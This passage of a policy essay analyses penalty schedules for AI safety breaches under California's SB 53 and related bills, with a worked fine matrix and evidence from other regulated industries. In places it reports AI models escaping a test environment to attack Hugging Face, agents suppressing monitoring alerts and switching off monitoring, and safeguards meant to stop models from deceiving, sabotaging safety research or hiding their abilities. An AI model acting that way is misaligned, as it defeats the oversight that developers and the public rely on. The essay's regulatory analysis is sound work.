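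Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough, and wants different bodies to compete over standards and methods of checking. He also wants them to oversee the whole company rather than each model, partly because developers now update models almost weekly. If a schedule sets fines per model, they become hard to count when nobody can tell where one model ends and the next begins.

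The more developers fear being sued, the more attractive the offer is. In the earlier poisoning example, protection from lawsuits would be worth $4 million on average against ordinary damages, and $104 million with Weil's punitive damages added. Developers would therefore have the most reason to accept Ball's oversight in a country that had adopted Weil's liability. If they accepted, victims would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

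Bodies that compete for developers also have a reason to be lenient with them. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards, with the government overseeing the bodies. Under the FRONTIER bill, by contrast, very large developers would have to use licensed verifiers.

### Principles first, detailed rules later

Before California or New York had passed its law, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that regulation of advanced AI begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely. Regulators and outside experts would closely watch how developers met them, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. The rules should probably become more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking.

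The advice depends on assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public's, and that officials can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more rules. They also think some requirements could be specific from the start. The 15-day and 72-hour deadlines are specific requirements of this kind.

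A fixed fine would be easy to attach to a missed deadline but riskier to attach to a vague duty, because a company would know the exact amount it would owe without knowing whether it had broken the rule.

### Favouritism and bargaining

Supporters of schedules reply that discretion depends too much on who exercises it. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves report that the US workplace safety agency imposed four civil penalties well above $100,000 under President Carter and none above that amount in President Reagan's first term. In Reagan's second term it imposed 57, of which 14 exceeded $1 million. Employers' conduct is unlikely to have changed that much. A schedule might have steadied the amounts, but it couldn't have made officials bring the cases.

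The danger is greater in AI, where a few rich companies would deal with the same few officials for years. Companies that could afford to negotiate longest would tend to pay the smallest fines. Two developers might commit the same breach, and one might pay $900,000 while the other promised to do better and paid $50,000. If the regulator had published no method, the first developer couldn't show that it had been treated unfairly, and the public couldn't tell whether the second had been cooperative or well connected.

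Supporters of discretion don't deny this. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, warns that money will capture and corrupt regulation unless a third party takes part. The book proposes giving citizens' groups a role in monitoring the regulator. But such a group would need to see what the regulator saw, and California keeps incident reports confidential to encourage companies to file them. That confidentiality also makes it harder to catch an official who is too lenient with companies.

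A regulator can reduce that conflict by setting the terms of its leniency in advance, as EPA does with its 100% and 75% discounts. EPA also makes its agreements under the policy public, so a company that got no discount can see which companies did.

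## Can an AI safety breach be scored before anyone is hurt?

The EPA has already published its base penalties, so it can promise companies a 75% discount for reporting their own violations. An AI regulator would have to set those base penalties first. Gabriel Weil doubts that anyone can measure in advance how dangerous an AI model is. If he is right, a penalty table for AI would only make guesses look exact. His doubt is easier to judge against a table with actual numbers.

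### Proposals that score AI developers

The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from an advocacy group in Washington, would have made developers of the most capable models apply for permits. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a section-by-section commentary, officials would have scored each application on such things as the company's plan for detecting incidents, its record of forecasting what its models could do, and its resources and reputation. Three randomly chosen judges would then have decided within 60 days.

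These scores determined who could build a model, not the penalty for a violation. For violators, the commentary mainly describes lawsuits and prison. A developer that trained a model after being refused a permit risked 10 to 25 years in prison, while one that never applied risked only six months to a year. A company that expected a refusal would therefore have risked less by not applying, which is a failure of marginal deterrence.

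The bill also gave developers a reason to make their models do badly on tests. A company training a mid-sized model had to stop and report if the model reached 80% on any of the agency's benchmarks, and deliberately lowering a score was only a minor offence.

The commentary raises a concern about officials who would reason that "this checked off 7 boxes out of 10 so it gets a +7". When officials add up points, a company can make up for weak security with a good insurance plan. A penalty grid avoids this because the official looks up likelihood and extent together, so neither can cancel the other.

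The group's second model bill, a year later, would require independent auditors to certify a model's safeguards before a federal office issued a permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). It would exempt developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. The announcement also covers liability and emergency powers, but gives no amounts for civil fines.

### A trial schedule

The schedule below is an original illustration that no regulator or legislature has adopted, and its dollar amounts are meant only to show how the parts interact. It follows the order of EPA's method for toxic chemicals and uses SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

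**Nature.** Developers have duties to assess (run tests and judge risks), to control (keep safeguards working and models secure) and to inform (publish documents, report incidents and tell the truth). Three of the four failures that SB 53 penalises are failures to inform. The fourth, a developer's failure to follow its own framework, can involve any of the three duties.

To score circumstances, the official estimates how likely 30 days of the same conduct would have been to end in harm, given the safeguards still working. For a duty to inform, this means the chance that someone with the right information would have prevented the harm. The period is fixed because the schedule counts days separately. Otherwise a long lapse would raise both the likelihood and the day count, and the company would pay twice for the length of the lapse.

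- **Level 1:** at least 1 in 100
- **Level 2:** from 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100
- **Level 3:** from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000
- **Level 4:** below 1 in 10,000

The official scores **extent** by the worst credible harm and the number of people exposed to it. The lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, is California's definition of a catastrophe. The upper threshold is close to "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

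| Extent | Death or permanent injury | Temporary injury | Financial damage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people or more | Not used | $100 billion or more |
| B | 51 to 999 people | 1,000 people or more | $1 billion to $100 billion |
| C | 50 people or fewer | Fewer than 1,000 people | Less than $1 billion |

If a breach could have led to several kinds of harm, the official scores each one and uses the highest amount in this matrix:

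| Likelihood | Extent A | Extent B | Extent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Level 2 | $600,000 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| Level 3 | $300,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Level 4 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The schedule counts each day that a company breaches a duty to control as a separate violation, as EPA does for violations involving making or using a chemical. It counts a skipped test or a false document once. It counts a late document once for every 30 days or part of 30 days, which gives the company some reason to file it eventually without letting the penalty for a clerical error grow into the millions.

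Frequent updates make models hard to count, so the schedule counts violations by duty, and a filter that protects five models counts as one safeguard. The drawback is that a company pays the same penalty for exposing one product as for exposing five, unless the extra users raise the extent of the breach.

The official then adds 25% for a deliberate breach and adds the economic benefit once. The schedule makes no adjustment for turnover.

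### Three breaches scored

In the first case, a developer finishes the transparency report for a new model on time, but an employee forgets to post it until 20 days after the launch. Tests had found no dangerous abilities in the model, and the worst credible harm is a leak of customers' data. Reading the report probably wouldn't have helped anyone prevent a leak.

In the second case, the hypothetical developer runs its model for 30 days without the filter for requests about biological weapons, but still monitors customers' accounts. At the odds assumed earlier, the $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over the month, which only just reaches level 3. The poisoning has a one in five chance, which is level 1, but its extent is C, so the penalty is $100,000 a day, compared with $300,000 for the disaster.

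In the third, a developer states that its model refused all 200 test requests for help attacking a power grid, when it actually helped with 12. The false claim appears in the public report and in a summary sent to the state. An attack could cut power to hospitals and kill more than 50 people, and nobody outside the company knows to take precautions. The company knew the claim was false and saved $200,000 by not fixing and retesting the model.

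| | Late report | Missing safeguard | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Inform | Control | Inform |
| Circumstances | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Extent | C | A | B |
| Amount in the matrix | $10,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Violations | 1 | 30 | 2 |
| Subtotal | $10,000 | $9,000,000 | $600,000 |
| After 25% for a deliberate breach | $10,000 | $11,250,000 | $750,000 |
| Economic benefit | $0 | $60,000,000 | $200,000 |
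| Sum | $10,000 | $71,250,000 | $950,000 |
| Cap | $1,000,000 | $30,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| **Fine** | **$10,000** | **$30,000,000** | **$950,000** |

The $10,000 figure applies only if the report was ready before the launch. If the company had launched before writing it, the official would have to add whatever the company earned by launching early, and the late report might be an expensive breach.

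The likelihood score for the missing safeguard is the softest number in the table. This is what happens if the official moves it by one level in either direction:

| Likelihood | 30 days at the matrix amount | After 25% | With the $60 million gain | Fine under the daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | $18 million | $22.5 million | $82.5 million | $30 million |
| Level 3 | $9 million | $11.25 million | $71.25 million | $30 million |
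| Level 4 | $3 million | $3.75 million | $63.75 million | $30 million |

The fine stays the same whether the gravity-based penalty doubles or falls by two-thirds, because the company's gain alone is twice the cap. Even without a cap, a one-level change would alter the total by only 11% to 16%, and every total would be far below the $240 million needed to make the breach unprofitable. If a court treated the lapse as a single violation under SB 53, the fine would be $1 million at every level.

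The fine for the false statement is more sensitive to a change in level because the company gained little from the statement. Lowering the level by one cuts the fine from $950,000 to $575,000, and raising it by one increases the fine to $1.45 million.

So Weil's doubt about measuring danger matters most for breaches that earn the company almost nothing. For a very profitable breach, experts could disagree about the likelihood of harm without changing what the company pays. It would be more useful to debate the size of the gain, which is also uncertain but leaves some evidence in the company's accounts.

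### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The most prominent claim so far that a company broke SB 53 concerned a more basic question than the likelihood of harm. It involved OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI treated as "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model at this level. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The duty at issue is therefore to comply with one's own framework.

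OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. On its reading, the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model.

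Its critics disputed both points. Nathan Calvin, who had explained SB 1047's amendments and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for working alone. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

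The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement step over this allegation has become public.

An official could find some of the facts needed to score a breach in public documents. Around the release of GPT‑5.3‑Codex, OpenAI listed its safeguards as safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities, and enforcement that draws on threat intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* adds that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the high threshold but treated it as high anyway.

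| Part of the score | What is public | What the official would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a breach | The framework's wording and OpenAI's later clarification | What the clause meant on the day of release, and how autonomous the model was |
| Circumstances | A list of working safeguards | Whether they would have stopped a model acting against its developer, as well as a malicious user |
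| Extent | OpenAI's cautious "high" rating | What the model could actually do |
| Violations | The release date | When the disputed safeguards came into use, if they ever did |
| Culpability | OpenAI's statement that it complied | What staff and lawyers advised before the launch |
| Economic benefit | Nothing specific | What a delay would have cost |

The parties mainly disagreed about how to read one sentence, and better risk measurement would not settle that. If OpenAI's reading is right, the fine is zero and the other five rows don't matter. If it is wrong, and the possible harm was of extent A, the trial schedule allows $100,000 to $1 million a day before adjustments.

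California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the Attorney General's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Press reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, not a demand for penalties under SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson says the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

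After an attack on a real victim, the state has thus chosen general laws and a remedy based partly on the company's gain. Its lawyers may simply have wanted stronger remedies than $1 million per violation, so the choice doesn't show that SB 53's penalties are unworkable.

The suit also shows how little information an official may have for scoring a breach. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI points to the technical and independent reports it has published, and no court has tested either side's account.

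### Rankings that come out backwards

Even with all the facts, a grid can put two breaches in the wrong order. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved this for risk matrices in general in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). The trial schedule has the fault too:

- **Breach 1** has a 1-in-900 chance of killing 1,000 people. It is level 2 and extent A, so the matrix gives $600,000. The expected toll is about 1.1 deaths.
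- **Breach 2** has a 1-in-1,100 chance of killing 100,000 people. It is level 3 and extent A, so the matrix gives $300,000. The expected toll is about 91 deaths.

The second breach is about 82 times as dangerous but carries half the penalty. This is partly because extent A has no upper limit, and a regulator could add another column for the largest disasters. A finer grid would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. On a chart of likelihood against harm, breaches with the same expected harm lie along a curve, while the cells have straight edges, so some pairs near an edge will always be ranked in the wrong order.

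Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random choice when the most severe risks tend to be the least likely. AI risks probably follow that pattern, with many small frauds and few or no catastrophes.

This fault matters more for deciding which hazard to fix first than for setting fines. A fine doesn't have to match the expected harm exactly if it takes away the profit. But ranking breaches in the wrong order still weakens marginal deterrence, because a company choosing between these two would save $300,000 a day by picking the worse one.

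### How far apart honest scorers could be

Each likelihood level in the trial schedule covers a factor of ten, but an official who misjudges the chance of harm can still put a violation in the wrong level. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 2,000, in the middle of level 3. An official who is wrong by up to a factor of three could estimate anything from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 670, which is level 3 or level 2. If officials are wrong by up to a factor of ten, three of the four levels are possible, and the daily amount for extent A ranges from $100,000 to $600,000.

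Nursing-home inspectors have much better evidence than an AI regulator would, and they still miss serious problems. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined repeat inspections that federal staff made soon after state inspections. In about 15% of them, federal staff found at least one problem in the grid's two most serious rows that the state inspectors had not cited. Some of these problems may have arisen between the two visits.

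Experts have begun to estimate the probability of some AI risks. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

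The safeguards and the screening thus lowered the risk by about 1.1 percentage points a year, or roughly 1 in 1,100 a month. That is level 3 in the trial schedule, but it covers every developer and both kinds of protection. Nobody knows what share of the benefit comes from one company's filter. If it were a tenth, a month without the filter would add about 1 in 11,000 to the risk, which is level 4.

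Records of near misses could eventually give better estimates than surveys. California's Attorney General says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. That is a large number for this field, but an official can't turn it into a rate without knowing how many test runs there were. Eighty failures would be 0.8% of 10,000 runs but 0.0008% of 10 million. The official would also need to know how often such a loss of control leads to harm. Requiring developers to report the number of runs along with the incidents would add very little work.

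### Scoring with less guesswork

The simplest remedy is to score the uncertainty as a range. If the experts put the missing safeguard at level 3 or 4, the official would record a gravity-based penalty of $3 million to $9 million, and a published rule would determine which end to use. A sensible rule might use the lower end if the company has handed over its test results and the upper end if it has withheld them. Withholding the results would then add $6 million to the fine, unless the cap and the company's gain had already determined it.

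Regulators could also have outside assessors do the scoring instead of the company or the prosecutor. If five assessors worked separately and put the chance at 1 in 200,000, 1 in 50,000, 1 in 8,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 900, the median would be 1 in 8,000, which is level 3. A single assessor with an extreme view couldn't shift it. But a median doesn't help if the whole field shares a mistake, and many people who know these models well have worked for the companies that build them.

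The FRONTIER bill would give licensed verifiers a role like an assessor's. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, they would have access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time and would judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is harder to judge than the question in the trial schedule, because the verifier must also value the benefits. Each developer would hire its own verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill would address this through federal licensing and an annual report to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

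A third remedy replaces the guessed probability with a count of what still worked:

| Level | Safeguards still working against the same harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | One, but untested or already beaten in a test |
| 3 | One that has passed an outside test |
| 4 | Two or more independent ones that have passed outside tests |

The hypothetical developer still monitored its customers' accounts. If that monitoring had passed an outside test, the breach would still be level 3, and the official wouldn't have had to estimate the chance of a disaster. Two officials with the same records should usually agree on this score. Scoring this way also rewards a company for having a second safeguard.

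The table's main weakness is that it relies on safeguards being independent, and they may not be. The Associated Press reports that, according to the California complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents running inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off the monitoring. A model that can do that may defeat several safeguards at once, so a company could list four safeguards and be no safer than with one. The table also can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a mediocre one if both passed. It is still probably the best of the three remedies, because engineers can test the questions it leaves in dispute.

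To score the extent of a breach before anyone is hurt, an official has to decide what the model could have done at its worst, and the only evidence may be the developer's own tests.

### Fewer promises to break

All these scores require a breach, and SB 53 lets a developer partly decide what counts as one. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires a company to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and change it when needed.

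Suppose one developer makes 40 specific promises and another makes five. Each promise has a 2% chance a year of an accidental lapse, and the average fine for a lapse is $1 million. The first developer can expect 0.8 lapses and $800,000 in fines a year, and the second can expect $100,000 in fines. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the difference is too small to matter much. But if counting each day of a lapse separately raised the average fine to $30 million, the gap would grow to $21 million a year. The larger fines needed for deterrence would therefore also give developers more reason to promise less.

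A company can also keep a safety promise in its policy but make it vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the version at issue in the Codex dispute, argues that the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A developer that promises only "sufficient" safeguards can dispute almost any lapse. A breach would be easier to prove if the developer promised that a filter would block 99% of a named set of requests, because anyone with the list could test it.

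SB 53 penalises a failure to publish a "compliant document", and the state could argue that a very vague framework isn't compliant. According to the National Law Review, a framework has to describe how the company sets risk thresholds and applies safeguards. Courts could also read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. Under that approach, OpenAI's description of the wording as "ambiguous" would have been a poor defence in the Codex dispute. A court might hesitate to apply it in a case about penalties, however.

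A formula could also set lower fines for breaking promises that went beyond the legal minimum. If the law required only five of the 40 promises and the other 35 carried a quarter of the normal fine, the careful developer's expected bill would fall from $800,000 to $275,000, which is still more than its vaguer rival would pay. Only a fine of zero for the extra promises would close the gap, but then those promises wouldn't be binding.

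The more direct method is to make every developer take on the same basic commitments. The FRONTIER bill would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, and companies would have to pass an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants a similar rule in one area, with SB 53 requiring monitoring of models in training or testing for behavior that could bypass another company's security. An official could check and score compliance with such a duty without interpreting any company's framework.

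*A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* argues that developers determined to get around technical rules will succeed, and that rules strict enough to stop them would burden everyone else. To set minimum requirements, officials would also have to decide within 180 days which safeguards are worth requiring, even though OpenAI says it can't yet measure how long its own model can work alone.

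## Do fines without harm change what companies do?

A regulator that can score an AI breach before anyone is hurt still needs to know whether a fine would change what companies do. Economists have studied how companies in older industries respond to the size of fines, the chance of being fined, publicity, and the treatment of repeat offenders. None of these studies isolates the effect of a published penalty formula.

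### One fine and the mills that watched

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited two common pollutants in its wastewater, and the mill had to report its discharges every month. Regulators imposed 24 fines for exceeding these limits during this period, with an average fine of $48,000.

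A fine made mills throughout the state about two-thirds less likely to break their limits over the following year. In a hypothetical state with 20 mills, each with a 2% monthly chance of a violation, one fine would cut the yearly total from about five violations to fewer than two. Nearly all of the effect came from mills learning that their regulator was willing to fine. The extra effect on the fined mill itself was too small to distinguish from chance.

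The statewide effect fell from 64% in the first year to about 27% in the second. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the EPA, lists the deterrence of other companies among the well-supported findings of this research, but says it is only likely that the effect fades.

The main weakness is that a state that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways too. Fines also tend to follow bad spells, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. This worry is fairly small, because the unexplained bad spells in the data lasted about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Mills may also have responded to fines by falsifying their reports, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present.

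Other researchers interviewed environmental inspectors and found that only part of the inspectors' work reaches the official records, and even less reaches the federal database that Shimshack and Ward used. When these researchers analyzed that database themselves, they found little evidence that either punishment or cooperation deterred companies. The two-thirds figure is therefore probably less certain than it looks. However, Gray and Shimshack (2011) concluded from a wider set of studies, in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, that enforcement reduces pollution as well as violations.

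The effect is surprisingly large for such small fines. The 24 fines come to about $2,700 for each of the 423 violations on record. Either the violations earned the mills very little, or managers feared something besides the money, such as bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that the money mattered. But regulators issued only 44 of them, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

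The study left out fines for paperwork and reporting errors, so its results for mills apply better to fines for missing safeguards than to fines for missing documents. Most of SB 53's penalties are for paperwork and reporting failures.

### The size of the fine and the chance of getting one

The mills responded much more to whether there had been a fine than to its size. Shimshack and Ward estimated that a 1% larger fine reduced the chance of a violation across the state by 0.11%. If that rate held for larger changes, doubling every fine would reduce violations by about 7%.

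The size of a fine may still matter. The fines ran from $500 to $600,000, and for many mills even a modest one may have exceeded the gain from a month of excess pollution. If a fine already makes the breach unprofitable, doubling it adds little deterrence. The hypothetical AI developer gained $60 million from its month without a safeguard, so raising its fine from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't deter it, but raising it to $240 million might.

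American penalties for hazardous-waste violations rose sharply in 1991. According to Shimshack and Ward, a 2002 study by the economist Sarah Stafford compared violations before and after the maximum penalty went up and found fewer afterward. She had no data on the fines companies actually received, so the study measures how they responded to the fines they might face. It is therefore closer to a test of a published penalty schedule than the mill study is.

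A simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the same period. In addition, hazardous-waste records contain compliance results only for facilities that inspectors visited, as Stafford (2003) explains in *Assessing the Effectiveness of State Regulation and Enforcement of Hazardous Waste*. If inspectors start visiting different facilities, the recorded violation rate can change without any company behaving differently.

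The effect of the chance of punishment is harder to separate from the effect of its severity. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, studies of ordinary crime suggest that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity, while laboratory experiments find the reverse. Earlier studies of companies, including the one on paper mills, had estimated the two effects separately but never formally compared them.

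The mills provide little evidence about detection, because they reported their own violations every month. Inspections mostly checked the reports and the equipment, and one more inspection improved compliance much less than one more fine. At an AI developer, an audit may be the only way to discover that a filter is off, so audits could matter much more than inspections did at the mills.

### Harsher treatment for repeat offenders

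*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies the EPA's enforcement of air pollution rules. Repeat offenders face high fines and can become "high priority violators", a status that is itself a burden to most plants. The paper uses data from 2007 to 2013 to model how each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing that its record affects how the regulator will treat it.

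They then calculated what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly:

| | Damage from pollution | Total fines |
|---|---|---|
| With escalation | 100 | 100 |
| Without escalation, same total fines | 264 | 100 |
| Without escalation, same pollution | 100 | 619 |

Escalation saves so much partly because the threat of a larger fine gives a plant with a bad record a strong reason to invest before its next violation. If the plant does invest, the regulator never has to collect that fine.

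These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has observed the EPA enforcing the same rules without escalation. They also depend on plants planning ahead roughly as the model assumes. They still support charging more for repeat violations, which EPA's chemical policy and New York's AI law do but SB 53 does not.

### Publicity

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever its fine for a violation reached $40,000. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that the releases went to local media and industry trade publications.

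OSHA's policy required a press release for a $41,000 fine but not for a $39,000 one, though companies fined those amounts had probably done much the same thing. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff as a natural experiment to isolate the effect of publicity. It found that after a press release, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

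This is the strongest of the designs because it holds the fine almost constant while the publicity changes. Its main difficulty, which Johnson discusses in an appendix, is that he could see whether a workplace complied only if OSHA inspected it, and a press release might change which workplaces OSHA inspects. The fall in injuries makes this less worrying, since a change in inspections alone wouldn't obviously cause it.

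Employers seem to have complied to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect today, but Johnson points out that employees at companies such as Google now use social media to publicise bad practices. Investors can react too. Shimshack describes research in which companies with poor environmental records had lower stock market values, and those whose share prices fell then released fewer toxic chemicals.

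A fine on a leading AI developer would make the news without a press release, so an official announcement might add little. Announcing settlements would probably be more useful, because other developers learn nothing from a case when the regulator and the developer settle quietly.

### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence against small fines comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how many parents collected their children late at ten private centres over 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and they dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

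These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published data:

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The study describes the new level as almost twice the old one, but the rise in its counts is slightly larger. From week 9 to week 16, once parents had adjusted to the fine, the average was about 18.5, or 2.3 times the starting level.

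Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract didn't cover lateness, so they might have feared that the centre would eventually expel a child who was often collected late. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that nothing worse would happen. The second is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's patience, but once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they wanted. The price was attractive because a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Both explanations can account for parents still coming late after the fine ended.

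Gneezy and Rustichini studied parents at ten small day-care centres, not companies with compliance departments. They also accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. The centres recorded every late arrival, so the chance of detection stayed close to 100% and the result reflects the size and meaning of the fine.

For AI, the first explanation matters more. A developer that doesn't know how the state will respond to a missing safeguard may be cautious, but it has less reason for caution once it learns that the worst outcome is a $1 million fine for a breach worth $60 million. A published schedule of low fines could therefore weaken deterrence. It would remove less uncertainty than the day-care fine did, however, because the cap is already in the law.

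### No test of a known formula

The studies separate some of the possible causes but not all of them:

| Study | Size of the fine | Chance of punishment | Publicity | Known formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mills (Shimshack and Ward) | Small effect | Probably explains most of the effect | Not separated | Not tested |
| Hazardous waste (Stafford, 2002) | Violations fell after the increase | No data on actual enforcement | Not separated | Not separated from the increase |
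| Repeat polluters (Blundell and colleagues) | Mixed with escalation | Mixed with escalation | Not separated | Not tested |
| Workplace safety (Johnson) | Almost constant at the cutoff | Could change with inspections | Large effect | Not tested |
| Day-care centres (Gneezy and Rustichini) | A small fine backfired | Near certain | Not tested | Not separated from the fine |

To isolate the formula's effect, a researcher would need a regulator that started publishing its calculations without changing its average fine or its inspections. It would help if only some of its regional offices published them, so the others could serve as a comparison. The researcher should also look at which rules companies broke, because a count of violations alone would miss any marginal deterrence.

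Some evidence on knowledge of the rules supports the schedules. In a survey of Danish livestock farmers that Shimshack describes, those who knew the rules well had compliance levels 28% higher than those who didn't. He also cites a later study by Stafford, in which facilities that faced more complicated hazardous-waste rules were more likely to break them. But farmers who care about complying may also make more effort to learn the rules. Both findings also concern knowledge of what the law requires, not of the penalty for breaking it. A developer could know the exact penalty for every violation and still be unsure whether its framework requires a particular safeguard.

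### Fines on large technology companies

Data protection fines in Europe are a closer match for AI in the size of the companies and the fines, and they don't require proof that anyone lost money or was injured. The largest fines have a mixed record of changing what companies do.

Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021 over its use of personal data for advertising. Amazon appealed, which suspended the fine, and the first court to hear the case upheld the decision only in March 2025. A delay of three years and eight months cuts the real cost of a fine by about a quarter, if the company owes no interest and discounts future payments at 8% a year.

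In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine under Europe's privacy law, for sending European users' data to the United States, and ordered it to stop. Meta appealed. That July, before the deadline for stopping, the EU approved a new legal basis for such transfers, so Meta continued them almost unchanged.

In January 2022 the French regulator announced a €150 million fine against Google for making cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, harder to refuse than to accept. It gave the company three months to fix this or pay €100,000 a day. In April Google introduced a button to reject all cookies, first in France and then across Europe.

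The daily penalty would have taken more than four years to equal the original fine, so its size probably wasn't decisive. The demand was easy to understand, anyone could check whether Google had met it, and the change was cheap to make. But the change didn't end disputes over Google's wider approach to consent. In September 2025 the same regulator fined the company €325 million over advertising in Gmail and cookies placed when people created accounts.

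These three cases have no comparison group, and each combines a fine with an order, publicity or a change in the law. They suggest that a regulator gets results faster when it names a specific, visible repair than when it targets a practice central to the business. Restoring a named AI safeguard would fall between the two, since the repair is specific but invisible to outsiders and may be expensive.

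### From paper mills to AI developers

The small number of AI developers isn't much of an obstacle. Twenty-three authorities regulated the 217 mills, an average of about nine mills each, which is similar to the number of leading AI companies. Those companies would all hear of a fine on a rival within hours. But the mill study assumes that each mill learns only from its own regulator. If California fined a developer, its rivals would learn that California was serious about enforcement, but not necessarily that New York or the European Commission was.

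Rare inspections are a bigger problem. Officials inspected each mill about once a year and had monthly measurements of its discharges, so they could tell whether the violation rate fell. An AI regulator mostly has the developer's own documents. If reported incidents fell after a large fine, the regulator wouldn't know whether developers were having fewer incidents or reporting fewer. Incident reports need some outside check before anyone can use them to measure deterrence.

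In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argued that a large laboratory would treat the $10 million fine in an early version of New York's law as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could ruin a small one. This is a prediction, and he gives no data on how any laboratory has behaved. New York later cut the fine to $1 million, which makes it less dangerous to small companies but even less of a deterrent to large ones.

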